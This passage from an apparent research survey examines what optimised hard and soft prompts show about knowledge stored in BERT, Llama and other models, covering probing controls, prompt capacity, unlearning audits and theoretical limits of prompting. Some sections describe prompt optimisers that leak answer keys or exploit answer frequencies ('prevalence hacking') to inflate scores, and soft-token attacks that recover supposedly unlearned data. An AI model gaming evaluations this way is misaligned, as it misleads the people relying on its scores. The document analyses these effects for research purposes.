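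### Predicting facts from other facts

The training facts and the test facts don't overlap, but they follow some of the same patterns. The simplest is that one answer may be much more common than the rest. In LAMA, 60% of the native-language facts have the answer "French", and 72% of the continent facts have the answer "Antarctica". A program that always gives the most common object from the training facts gets 17.3% of LAMA right. (The 22% baseline mentioned earlier probably uses the most common answers in LAMA itself.)

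Words in the subject's name can also give the answer away. To measure this, Zhong and colleagues fitted a Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and answers occur together. For a subject whose name consists of the words $w_1,\dots,w_k$, it picks the object with the highest score:

$$\hat{o}=\arg\max_{o}\;P(o\mid r)\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(w_i\mid o)$$

The first factor is the share of relation r's training facts that have object o. The others reflect how often each word appears in the names of subjects with that object. The classifier adds one to every count, so a word that never occurred with an object lowers that object's score without reducing it to zero.

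This classifier scored 24.6%, about four-fifths of BERT's score with hand-written prompts, although it contains no language model and its training data included no facts about the test subjects. It did especially well on manufacturers, scoring 62.0%, compared with 8.9% for always giving the most common answer. If the training facts include several cars with "Chevrolet" in their names, the classifier will give the right manufacturer for the Chevrolet Impala. For the relation "member of", it scored 59.6% against 2.2%, apparently because training on some football associations taught it to link the word "football" to FIFA, which is also the right answer for other football associations.

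### BERT with random weights

However, a prompt might not be able to use these patterns. To test this, Zhong and colleagues optimised prompts for two versions of BERT without some or all of what it had learned in training.

In the random-weights control, every weight in the network is a random number. This model has no facts to recall, so whatever a prompt achieves must come from the training facts. But random weights also make it harder to find a good prompt, so a failure may only mean that the search did not find one.

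The random-embeddings control keeps BERT's trained layers but replaces its token vectors with random ones. BERT uses the same table of vectors to read its input and to choose its answer, so "Dante" and "Florence" have arbitrary vectors in both places. The model can no longer use what it learned about particular words, but a prompt can still use the trained layers.

Zhong and colleagues also fine-tuned both versions on the training facts to see how much a method that changes all the weights could learn from them. The scores for the two controls below are averages over the 41 relations.

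| Method | Trained BERT | Random embeddings | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 25.8% | 21.0% |

With random weights, OptiPrompt scored almost as high as the program that always gives the most common answer, and nearly all its correct answers were the most common object. With random embeddings, the most common object accounted for about 16 of the 20.3 points. Some of the rest came from the words in names. On "member of", OptiPrompt scored 45.8%, while always answering with the most common object would score 2.2%. Even a random embedding for "football" is the same every time the word appears, so a prompt can probably still make the model connect it to FIFA.

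AutoPrompt's behaviour on trained BERT suggests that its prompts can supply answers, even though it scores 0% with random weights. For six relations, its prompts made trained BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The prompt for "position held" contained the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by removing prompts that contained proper nouns or correct answers, but this did not exclude "consecrated", which is neither.

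The word "consecrated" in the prompt indicates that many of the people in the dataset are bishops, and BERT can use this information because it has learned to associate the word with bishops. A model with random weights has not learned this association, so the control can underestimate how much information about the dataset a short text prompt gives a trained model.

Readable prompts can do this too. With the hand-written template for the same relation, which ends in "has the position of", BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time. With the version that Jiang and colleagues' method selected, which adds the word "a", it answered "bishop" 50.9% of the time. Only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops, and readers would not guess from the wording that the second template favours that answer.

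The 32-point gap between 16.6% and 48.6% doesn't measure the share of facts that BERT recalled. BERT may encode some facts that are also easy to guess, and the search may exploit the patterns better with a trained model.

### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues therefore sorted the test facts by whether they could be predicted from the training facts. They called a fact "easy" if Naive Bayes or either of the fine-tuned random models predicted it correctly, and "hard" otherwise. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

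| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Mined or paraphrased | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Compared with the hand-written prompts, AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on easy facts and only 2.4 on hard ones. Most of its improvement on LAMA is therefore poor evidence that BERT knew more than the templates had shown. OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. The 8.7-point gain suggests that OptiPrompt did extract some facts that the templates had missed.

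The results for single relations show several different things behind these averages.

| Relation | Hand-written | OptiPrompt | OptiPrompt, random weights | Hard facts only, hand-written / OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position played in a team | 0.5% | 44.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% / 4.3% |
| Country of citizenship | 0.0% | 47.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% / 39.0% |
| Administrative region of a place | 23.3% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 23.9% / 39.4% |
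| Place of birth | 21.1% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 14.4% / 14.0% |

When the task was to name the position a player has in a team, OptiPrompt did barely better on trained BERT than on a BERT with random weights. The most common answer is "midfielder", and a prompt that always produces it gets most of the available score.

Citizenship is a different case because the hand-written template, "[X] is … citizen", calls for an adjective, while the answer key contains the names of countries. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT filled the blank with "Danish", which is the wrong country, but "Norwegian" would also have been marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues' template, "is a citizen of", raised accuracy from 0.0% to 41.5%. An optimised prompt can indicate what form the answer should take, and the model may then supply the country itself. This elicits the fact, but the jump from zero greatly exaggerates how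 badly BERT had been doing.

The administrative regions are the best evidence of elicitation in this table, because a model with random weights scored almost nothing on them and OptiPrompt still gained 15.5 points on the hard facts. Some individual answers also suggest elicitation. OptiPrompt correctly produced Oslo and Ottawa as the places where Francis Hagerup and William Lyon Mackenzie King had worked, while AutoPrompt produced Copenhagen and Montreal. But OptiPrompt also placed Snowdon in Antarctica and named IBM as the maker of a Nintendo disc drive, which suggests that it had learned to favour answers that were common in its training data.

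Zhong and colleagues warn that hard facts may still be predictable from the training data by some method they didn't try, and their own results for capitals support this. With random embeddings, OptiPrompt named about 83 of 702 capitals correctly (11.8%). The easy group contains only two facts from this relation, so around 80 of these correct answers must count as hard. BERT's trained layers can probably still copy a word from the subject's name into the answer, which is enough for an item like "The capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo".

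Conversely, BERT may well have learned some facts in the easy group, such as that Porsche makes the Porsche Cayenne, even though anyone could guess that from the name. The split shows which facts a simpler method can predict, but not how BERT arrived at a particular answer.

The controls are more useful for comparing models. On a slightly smaller test set, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the smaller BERT and 52.7% with the larger one. With random weights, the larger network scored slightly lower than the smaller one, at 19.3% against 19.9%, which suggests that it isn't just better at exploiting training facts. Zhong and colleagues tentatively conclude that the larger BERT stores 1–2% more of LAMA's facts. That seems reasonable, although a trained network may exploit patterns in ways that the same network with random weights can't.

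### How many answers fit into a prompt

The size of a prompt limits how many separate answers it can hold. AutoPrompt's prompts have five tokens, and BERT's vocabulary has about 29,000. A choice among N equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits, so the whole prompt carries at most

$$5\times\log_2 29{,}000\approx 74\ \text{bits}$$

Suppose a relation has 200 equally likely possible objects. Naming one takes $\log_2 200\approx 7.6$ bits. Dividing the prompt's 74 bits by 7.6 gives about 9.7, so the prompt can't reliably convey a list of more than nine answers.

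Counting the possibilities gives the same result. There are about $2\times10^{22}$ prompts of five tokens and about $5\times10^{20}$ possible lists of nine answers, so in principle every list could have its own prompt. With ten answers there are about $10^{23}$ lists, more than the number of prompts. Nine is also a generous estimate, because it assumes that every prompt works as a perfect code for the model and doesn't have to specify which question each answer belongs to.

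So AutoPrompt can't have stored the birthplaces of hundreds of people in five tokens, but it can easily have stored "usually French". Picking French from 200 options takes 7.6 bits and is enough to answer 60% of LAMA's native-language questions. The remaining 66 bits leave room for a few exceptions and rules about names.

A short prompt's training score also can't be much better than its score on new facts. Suppose the n training facts and the new facts come at random from the same source. A standard result for choosing among a finite number of candidates then says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference for a prompt of m tokens from a vocabulary V is at most

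$$\sqrt{\frac{m\ln|V|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With five tokens, 800 training facts and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.18, so a prompt that gets 60% of the training facts right should get at least about 42% of new facts right. The bound loosens as the number of examples falls. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), which develops bounds for hard prompts, also describes overfitting as a particular danger when examples are few.

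Testing on held-out facts protects against memorised lists but not against a pattern such as "usually French", which holds for the new facts too. Good performance on new facts could come from recall or from a well-chosen guess, so held-out data can't show whether the answers were stored in BERT.

Soft prompts can store much more information. Five vectors of 768 numbers, at 16 bits per number, hold 61,440 bits. In principle, that is enough to encode a list of about 8,000 answers, each chosen from 200 objects. OptiPrompt had only 800 training facts per relation, so its prompt could have stored every answer several times over. For a prompt of this size, the formula above gives a maximum difference of more than 100 points, so it sets no useful limit on the difference.

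A model may not be able to use all those bits, because tiny changes to a vector may not affect the model's output. The nominal figure is therefore an upper limit, and finding the usable number of bits requires experiments.

### Soft prompts that carry whole texts

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, did this by training a separate vector to make a model reproduce each text, while keeping the model's weights fixed. They counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly.

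They chose three kinds of text to separate the vector's contribution from the model's. The first was books from Project Gutenberg, which the models may have seen in training. The second was fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, when the models had already come out. The third was random sequences of words, which knowing English doesn't help to predict.

To measure the vector's contribution, Kuratov and colleagues compared how uncertain the model was about the text with and without it:

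$$C_H=H_{\text{model}}-H_{\text{model}+\text{vector}}$$

Here H is the total number of bits needed to specify the text, given the model's predictions. If the model already assigns the next word a high probability, that word needs few bits, so a vector that makes it slightly more likely reduces H only slightly. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Text | Longest text reproduced | Extra tokens correct because of the vector | Bits from the vector |
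|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 tokens | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 tokens | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 623 | 4,541 |

The model did no better with the books than with fan fiction it could not have seen, so memorised training text explains little of the result. It reproduced only half as much random text, but the vector supplied nearly the same number of bits in all three cases. The natural texts could be longer because the model could predict many of their words from its knowledge of English, and the vector supplied the less predictable parts.

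For Llama-3.2-1B, a vector of 2,048 numbers can hold 32,768 bits, but its usable capacity on text from books was about 2,120 bits, or 6% of that. Usable capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for the same model to reproduce 7,168 tokens.

These measurements allow a rough guess about how much OptiPrompt could store. Pythia-160M, the smallest Pythia model in the study, also uses vectors of 768 numbers, and each vector supplied about 400 to 500 bits. Five would supply 2,000 to 2,500 bits, enough for roughly 260 to 330 answers from a list of 200 equally likely objects. But BERT is a different kind of model, and giving the right answer for each of hundreds of names is harder than producing a single text. OptiPrompt therefore seems unlikely to have memorised all 800 training facts for a relation with many different answers, though it had far more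 capacity than AutoPrompt.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues found a weakness in the 1,568-token result (*Progressive Cramming*, 2026). The 99% accuracy applies when the model sees the correct preceding text at every step. When it has to continue from its own output, an early mistake ruins the rest, and the mistakes tend to be in the first two tokens. When they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.96% with the correct preceding text and averaged about 40% without it.

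Tarasov and colleagues then lengthened the text one token at a time until the model no longer reproduced it perfectly. On average, one vector made Llama-3.1-8B write 1,438 tokens without error. The original figure therefore slightly overstated how much text the model could reproduce in free generation.

Related experiments found that soft prompts can encode long texts. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports that models ranging from GPT-2 to the Llama 3 family could reproduce a text exactly from a single trained vector, in both English and Spanish. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) used two vectors to make models produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass, without feeding any output back in.

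A model that can reproduce a text may not be able to use what it says. Tarasov and colleagues placed a trained vector in front of multiple-choice questions while leaving the original text in view. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage from four options, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%. On exam questions that required a written answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. When the researchers blocked the vector's influence on the first several layers, accuracy on HellaSwag recovered, but the model could no longer reproduce the text.

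Tarasov and colleagues call this "brittle steering". The vector makes the model write a particular string and disrupts its other abilities. If the string were "Dante was born in Florence", the model could write it without being able to answer a question about it.

### Facts about authors who never existed

Soft prompts can also make a model produce facts it never learned. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this while studying machine unlearning, which tries to remove chosen information from a trained model. Earlier researchers had used soft prompts to recover supposedly removed information, and had taken their success as a sign that the model still contained it.

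Chen and colleagues tested this reasoning with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented writers. The base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 can't have learned anything about these writers. The researchers compared the base models with versions fine-tuned on the invented facts and with versions that had gone through one of seven unlearning methods. For each model, they measured how many trained vectors it took to produce the answers.

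For Llama 2, the average was 3.07 vectors with the base model, 2.95 with the fine-tuned model and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning. The differences were not statistically significant for either Llama model, though the counts varied so much between questions that a small difference could have been missed. Even so, the method extracted facts about non-existent writers from a base model that was never trained on them, so extracting those facts from another model can't show that it has retained them.

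Chen and colleagues also tried strings of random characters. A single vector made the model write 150 characters, and ten vectors made it write more than 400. Each character was one of 94 symbols and so carried about 6.6 bits, which means the single vector supplied nearly 1,000 bits that the model could not have predicted. The researchers stopped at ten vectors because of the computing time, so 400 characters is not an upper limit.

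In these searches, Chen and colleagues trained each soft prompt towards the exact answer that it later produced, whereas OptiPrompt was tested on questions that its search hadn't used. The TOFU results therefore show that a soft prompt's output is no evidence of knowledge when the search had access to that output, but they don't show that OptiPrompt's correct answers on hard facts came from the prompt.

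The same study contains a better example of extraction, from a model that had gone through unlearning to remove information about Harry Potter. The model produced all the supposedly removed information when the researchers used a chat template and paraphrased the questions by hand. If a paraphrase doesn't mention the answer, the answer has to come from the model, so this is much stronger evidence that the unlearning had failed.

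### Answer keys in readable prompts

Hard prompts can also carry whole answers if they are long enough. Modern optimisers write prompts of hundreds or thousands of words, so the limit of nine answers no longer applies. In an experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser received the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't, so seeing the test examples added about 22 points.

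Answers can get into a prompt even if nobody intends it. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a system that optimises the instructions for a second model, which then writes the prompts. Without a limit on overlap with the reference answers, the search drifted towards instructions that led the second model to reveal the answer. Most of the prompts were genuine, but a few copied the answer word for word. None of the instructions explicitly required this. When the second model included an answer by accident, the score went up, and the search favoured the instructions that had produced that prompt.

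It is harder to tell how much such leaks matter. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to optimise the planning and research prompts of a system that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. GEPA wrote many of its 24 training questions into the prompts, along with their answers and sources. This material made up 52% of the final planning prompt and 39% of the final research prompt.

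The score combined the correctness of the answer with the quality of the citations. On 500 new questions, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781. These questions shared no topics with the training set, so the answer key can't have caused the gain. Lumer and colleagues then tested the prompts on the 24 training questions, where the key should have helped most. The gain was 0.090, almost the same as the 0.079 on new topics, and the system's rate of correct answers stayed at 92%. Some entries in the key didn't match the official answers.

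This shows that an answer key can fill half a prompt without explaining the gain, but not that answer keys are harmless in general. The system could already look up the answers and got 92% of them right with its original prompts, so the key could add very little. A model that had to answer from memory would probably have benefited more.

A version of the prompt without the answer key kept only general rules, such as supporting each claim with its own citation. On 100 new questions, it retained 0.047 of the total gain of 0.083. With so few questions, the remaining 0.036 could be due to chance.

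On the 24 validation questions that GEPA used to choose the best prompt, the gain was 0.202, more than twice the gain on new questions. The validation questions also had different topics from the training questions, so the key can't have helped there either, and memorisation doesn't explain the larger gain. Lumer and colleagues attribute it to the small number of questions and the noisy scoring. GEPA had produced seven candidates, and the one with the highest score had probably been lucky.

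Recent, readable prompts can also hint at which answers are common, as "usually French" did. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examines a long prompt for logic puzzles, some of which have the correct answer "unknown". The prompt strongly discouraged this answer, the rarest in the dataset, and said that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". The instruction first appeared after a batch in which the model had answered "unknown" every time. The claim is false, and it raises the score only because of how often each answer occurs in the dataset, which the paper calls "prevalence hacking". The prompt also told the model to dig deeper, so some of the benefit may have come from longer reasoning.

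That instruction would also raise the score on a test of more puzzles from the same source. *TextReg* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which prompts grow longer during optimisation and accumulate narrow instructions that suit the training examples. Such a prompt may keep its score on held-out examples from the same source but do worse on a harder or slightly different version of the task.

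## What can a prompt change when the model's weights are fixed?

A soft prompt can make a model produce a text that was absent from its training data, and a readable prompt can supply the meaning of a medical code. But some changes in behaviour seem to need new weights, however long one searches for a prompt. A successful prompt would be poor evidence of what a model learned in training if prompts could make it do almost anything. If prompts can do only certain things, a model may encode information that no prompt can extract.

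### Prompts as evidence about the task

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. They describe training as a loop that picks a task at random, generates a sequence of tokens from it, and adjusts the network's weights to predict each token better. The network receives no task label, so it has to infer the task from the tokens so far.

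A network with the smallest possible average error in this loop behaves like a Bayesian predictor. It starts with a prior probability for each task τ, which reflects how common the task was in training. The tokens s of the prompt then turn the prior into a posterior, and the network predicts the following tokens x by averaging over the tasks that are still plausible:

$$P(\tau\mid s)\propto P(s\mid \tau)\,P(\tau),\qquad P(x\mid s)=\int P(x\mid \tau)\,P(\tau\mid s)\,d\tau$$

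If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the posterior probability that the task is "translate into French" rises, and the model translates the fourth word. The word "consecrated" in AutoPrompt's prompt for BERT can work similarly, as evidence that the people in question are bishops.

Genewein and colleagues call a prompt optimal if the model then predicts the target task about as well as a predictor that knew the task from the start. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, a long enough prompt of ordinary tokens can always achieve this under one condition:

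$$P^{\text{target}}(\tau)=\delta(\tau=\tau^{*})\quad\text{and}\quad P^{\text{pre}}(\tau^{*})>0$$

The first part means the target is a single task, τ*. The second means the prior from training gives that task some weight. The right evidence can then concentrate the posterior on τ*.

This condition is much weaker than knowledge in the everyday sense. A network trained on coins of every bias can represent a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, but its weights don't contain the information that the next coin will have that bias. The prompt supplies this information and elicits the network's ability to predict such a coin.

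### Predicting a biased coin

Suppose a network trains on tosses from coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After n tosses with k heads, the ideal prediction for the next toss is

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

To make the network predict tosses of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, one can prompt it with eight tosses, exactly one of them heads, because (1 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.2.

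However, later tosses still move the estimate. If the first toss after the prefix is a head, the prediction rises to 3/11 (about 0.27), and a tail lowers it to 2/11 (about 0.18). A predictor that knew the coin's bias would stay at 0.2. A longer prefix makes the estimate more stable. After 98 tosses with 19 heads, the prediction is again 0.2, and another head raises it only to 0.208. The ideal predictor can therefore get as close as one likes to the best performance on this coin, but only with a long prompt.

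### Why no prefix gives a mixture of two coins

The condition fails if the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, with equal probability and then tosses it repeatedly. The best predictions start at 0.5 and move quickly towards 0.2 or 0.8 as the tosses show which coin was picked. The table compares these predictions with the network's ideal ones.

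| Tosses since the prompt | Best prediction for the two coins | Uniform prior, no prefix | Uniform prior, prefix of four heads and four tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Five heads, five tails, one head | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The balanced prefix gives the right prediction for the first toss, but it makes the network too confident that the coin is fair. With a uniform prior, the posterior after k heads in n tosses is proportional to $\tau^k(1-\tau)^{n-k}$, which has a single peak at k/n. A half-and-half mixture has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and adding tosses only narrows the single peak.

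The obstacle comes from this particular prior. A network trained only on the two coins would give them equal weight without any prefix. A prior with a gap in the middle could also keep two peaks after a balanced prefix. Genewein and colleagues consider such exceptions rare and somewhat artificial. Large language models may be less restricted, since their training text contains instructions that involve random choices. The coin result doesn't rule out that a model could follow a prompt to pick one of two characters at random and stay in that role.

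### Tasks outside the training distribution

The other negative case is a task that requires behaviour unlike anything in training. A coin with a bias of 0.37 doesn't count as such a task, even if no training coin had exactly that bias, because the uniform prior covers it.

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit easier to see by using a narrower prior. Some of its networks train only on coins that land heads with a probability of 0.2 or 0.7. The ideal prediction is then always a weighted average of the two, so no prompt can make the network predict heads with a probability of 0.9. It is much harder to tell which tasks are new to a large language model, because nobody knows the distribution of tasks in its training text.

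The same prior shows why the best prompt may look nothing like the task. To make the network predict the 0.7 coin, one might try a prompt of ten tosses with seven heads, which favours the 0.7 coin over the 0.2 coin by about 340 to 1. Ten heads in a row favour it by about 276,000 to 1, so they are a better prompt, although the 0.7 coin would rarely produce them. A reader who didn't know about the 0.2 coin would probably take the prompt to mean "always heads". Optimised prompts may therefore look strange at least partly because they have to rule out alternatives that depend on the model's training.

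### The coin experiments

Genewein and colleagues tested the account on a small Transformer with one attention layer and a small LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. They trained both on sequences of 100 tosses from coins with uniformly random biases. They then searched for prefixes of length six, using sequences of 50 tosses from the target, and tested the prefixes they found on sequences of 200 tosses.

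For hard prompts, they tried all 64 possible sequences of six tosses. They also trained three kinds of soft prefix. The most flexible was the usual soft prompt, here six vectors of 128 numbers each. For comparison, they trained all or part of the networks' weights on the target. One partial method was LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices.

When the target was a single coin of bias 0.2, the soft prompt made both networks predict as well as possible. No hard prompt of the same length did this, nor did any of the other soft prefixes. The soft prompt put the networks into internal states that no sequence of real tosses produces, but their later predictions remained stable and were only slightly worse at 200 tosses.

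With the two-coin mixture as the target, soft prompts improved the predictions but did not reach the best possible performance, even when lengthened to 25 vectors. Training all the weights did reach it, as did LoRA on the Transformer. The Bayesian theory strictly covers only ordinary tokens, so it did not guarantee that soft prompts would fall short here.

### Soft prompts on an untrained Transformer

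Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for networks with random weights, which had never been trained on coin tosses. With a soft prompt of six vectors, the untrained Transformer predicted the two-coin mixture almost as well as the ideal predictor, and it did nearly as well on coins with uniformly random biases. Both tasks require the network to keep adjusting its predictions to earlier tosses, so the prompt can't have worked by storing one fixed answer.

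A good score with a soft prompt is therefore weak evidence that training gave the model the ability. Tuning the prompt's 768 adjustable numbers on 256,000 sequences from the target task was enough to create the behaviour with the Transformer's untrained layers. This may work partly because an attention layer averages over earlier tokens, and the average of a series of coin tosses is the share of heads, which is most of what a predictor needs here.

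The untrained Transformer's predictions got worse soon after the 50th toss, the length used in the search. With the pretrained networks and the single coin, the soft prompt kept working well up to 200 tosses. Testing on longer inputs might therefore help reveal when a prompt produces a makeshift solution, although these results come from different target tasks and a very simple setting.

The result also depends on the network and the task. Soft prompts had very little effect on the untrained LSTM, though the search may not have finished. Zhong and colleagues' soft prompts for a BERT with random weights mostly led it to give the most common answer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), trained prefixes for a GPT-2 with random weights barely beat always guessing the most common label. With the trained GPT-2, the same method matched or beat ordinary probes. It is probably much harder to get random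 layers to perform tasks that require information about thousands of words than to count heads and tails. How much a prompt can create by itself therefore needs to be measured for each task, by running the same search on an untrained copy of the model.

### How a prefix affects attention

The Bayesian account describes what a model predicts, but not how a prompt changes the computation. A Transformer combines information from different tokens through attention. At each position, an attention layer gives every visible token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens.

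*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyses how adding a prefix changes this average. Prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), trains extra vectors at every layer, whereas a soft prompt adds them only at the input. In Li and Liang's experiments, performance dropped significantly when they trained only the input vectors. Any hard prompt can be written as a soft prompt, and any soft prompt as a prefix, so a limit on prefixes also applies to soft and hard prompts.

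Suppose a word gives 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention to three tokens in the user's text. If a prefix then takes half of the attention, the three tokens get 30%, 15% and 5%. Their shares have shrunk, but the ratio is still 6:3:1. With a single prefix vector s, the output at position i becomes

$$t_i^{\text{prefix}}=\alpha_i\,W_V s+(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the output without the prefix, $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and $W_V$ is one of the model's fixed weight matrices. The prefix pulls the output towards the vector $W_V s$, which is the same for every input, and the input affects only how strong the pull is. Changing the model's weights can rearrange the attention so that the word attends mostly to the third token.

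Petrov and colleagues illustrate the limit with a small Transformer that they trained only to sort numbers in ascending order. It could sort in descending order after full fine-tuning, but not with a trained prefix. For the list 2, 6, 0, 1, 4, 6, 3, 0, 1, 2, the prefix-tuned model's output began 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, which is wrong for either order. The model still attended to the small numbers first. The number of trainable values doesn't explain such failures, because fine-tuning the same number of weights could be enough to learn a new task.

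"When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?" concludes that prefixes can elicit skills the model learned in pretraining, and combine them to solve some tasks similar to those it was trained on, but may be unable to teach a task that needs a new pattern of attention. If this is right, a successful prompt would be fairly good evidence that the model already had the necessary skills.

### Does the limit hold in deep models?

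The argument holds exactly only if the prefix leaves the vectors for the user's text unchanged, which is guaranteed only in the first layer. The second layer computes its attention from the first layer's output, which the prefix has already shifted, so the ratio between the three tokens can change. Petrov and colleagues confirmed their formula on LLaMA, but only for its first layer. They also softened their claim. An earlier abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* describes soft prompts and prefixes as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, while the 2024 version has "potentially less expressive".

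Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that the limit doesn't carry over to deep models. They trained prefixes for two language models, LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and examined attention in the last layer. After removing the prefix's share of attention and rescaling the rest, they found that attention among the user's tokens had changed significantly. This is a counterexample to the simple version of the claim, though they compared only one text from each of two datasets.

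Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared the Qwen model's activations with and without a prefix, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the two sets match in structure. The score was 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 after LoRA training. They treat the scores as an approximate measure of changes in attention. But a pull of varying strength towards a fixed vector would also change the activations, so the scores add little to the argument about attention.

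They attribute the poor results of prefix-tuning on modern models to a trade-off that follows from the same formula. A long prefix takes so much attention that too little is left for the input, while a short one has little effect on a long input. This seems plausible and is compatible with Petrov and colleagues' analysis of a single layer. The measurements show that a prefix can change attention in a deep model, but not that it can produce whatever pattern a new task needs. The argument about attention is therefore a reason to expect limits, but it doesn't prove that a particular skill in a large model must have existed before the prompt.

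### Transformers built to obey prompts

Other results seem to suggest that prompts have no such limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a Transformer that can approximate any function in a very broad class, given the right prompt for that function. The class contains all functions between sequences whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

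Petrov and colleagues prove a similar result for a single soft vector. If a vocabulary has three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question. A hard prompt of one token has three possible values, so it can select at most three of these assignments. They construct a Transformer in which one soft vector can select any of the 27. The vector contains the list of answers, and the network's weights look up the right one.

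In both cases, the mathematicians choose the weights so that the network will follow prompts, much as designers build a computer to run any program. The proofs don't show that a given language model, whose weights come from training on text, can be steered in the same way. Some of the constructions are also far from practical. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated that one of them, by Jerry Hu and others, would need a prompt length above $10^{10^{640}}$ (the universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms) to store two short input-output pairs with vectors of BERT's size.

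Soft prompts can elicit more distinct outputs from real models than hard prompts can. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single soft vector instead, they found at least 46,812 different ten-token continuations. This is evidence that soft prompts have greater capacity, but that capacity is still far from enough to produce arbitrary functions.

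The Bayesian account has its own version of universality, in which an ideal predictor whose prior gives some weight to every computable process can be prompted to approximate any of them, including the two-coin mixture. But the prompt may have to be very long, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a short one would do. Large language models have a much broader prior than a network trained on coin flips, so they may lie somewhere between that network and the ideal predictor.

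### Limits on what prompts can store

Meyer and colleagues prove that, for a Transformer with any fixed weights, the number of arbitrary input–output pairs that a prompt can make the model reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Nearly identical prompts produce nearly identical outputs, so even soft prompts have only a finite number of noticeably different effects. As with AutoPrompt's five tokens, no soft prompt of a given length can produce most long lists of answers. Consistent with this limit, Kuratov and colleagues found that the usable capacity of their soft prompts grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors.

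The second limit is a ceiling that holds for prompts of any length. Beyond a certain number of pairs, the share of possible outputs that a prompt can produce falls exponentially, because attention takes averages and even an endless prompt can produce only a limited range of noticeably different averages. This ceiling may matter little in practice. Its formula contains an exponent equal to the number of dimensions of the model's vectors, which is 768 even for the smaller BERT, so the ceiling could be extremely high. Both theorems also concern arbitrary outputs, most of which would be useless, so they don't imply that any particular useful set of answers is out of reach.

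Prompts are much more limited when the model has only one layer. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove that no prompt of any length can make such a model fit certain small datasets. Meyer and colleagues extend this result to layers with several attention heads, under weaker assumptions. Practical language models have dozens of layers, so these results are more informative about how prompting works than about the models people use.

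### Hard prompts

Hard prompts have further limits because they can use only the vectors of existing tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that hard prompts are incomplete: for some sets of questions, no Transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to give every possible set of answers with a low loss. The proof uses two questions for which the model's outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer, so no prompt can make the model answer them very differently. The theorem allows prompts whose length grows as any fixed power of the answers' length, and it puts no cap on the length of the answers. If the answers have a maximum length, a specially built Transformer can avoid the problem.

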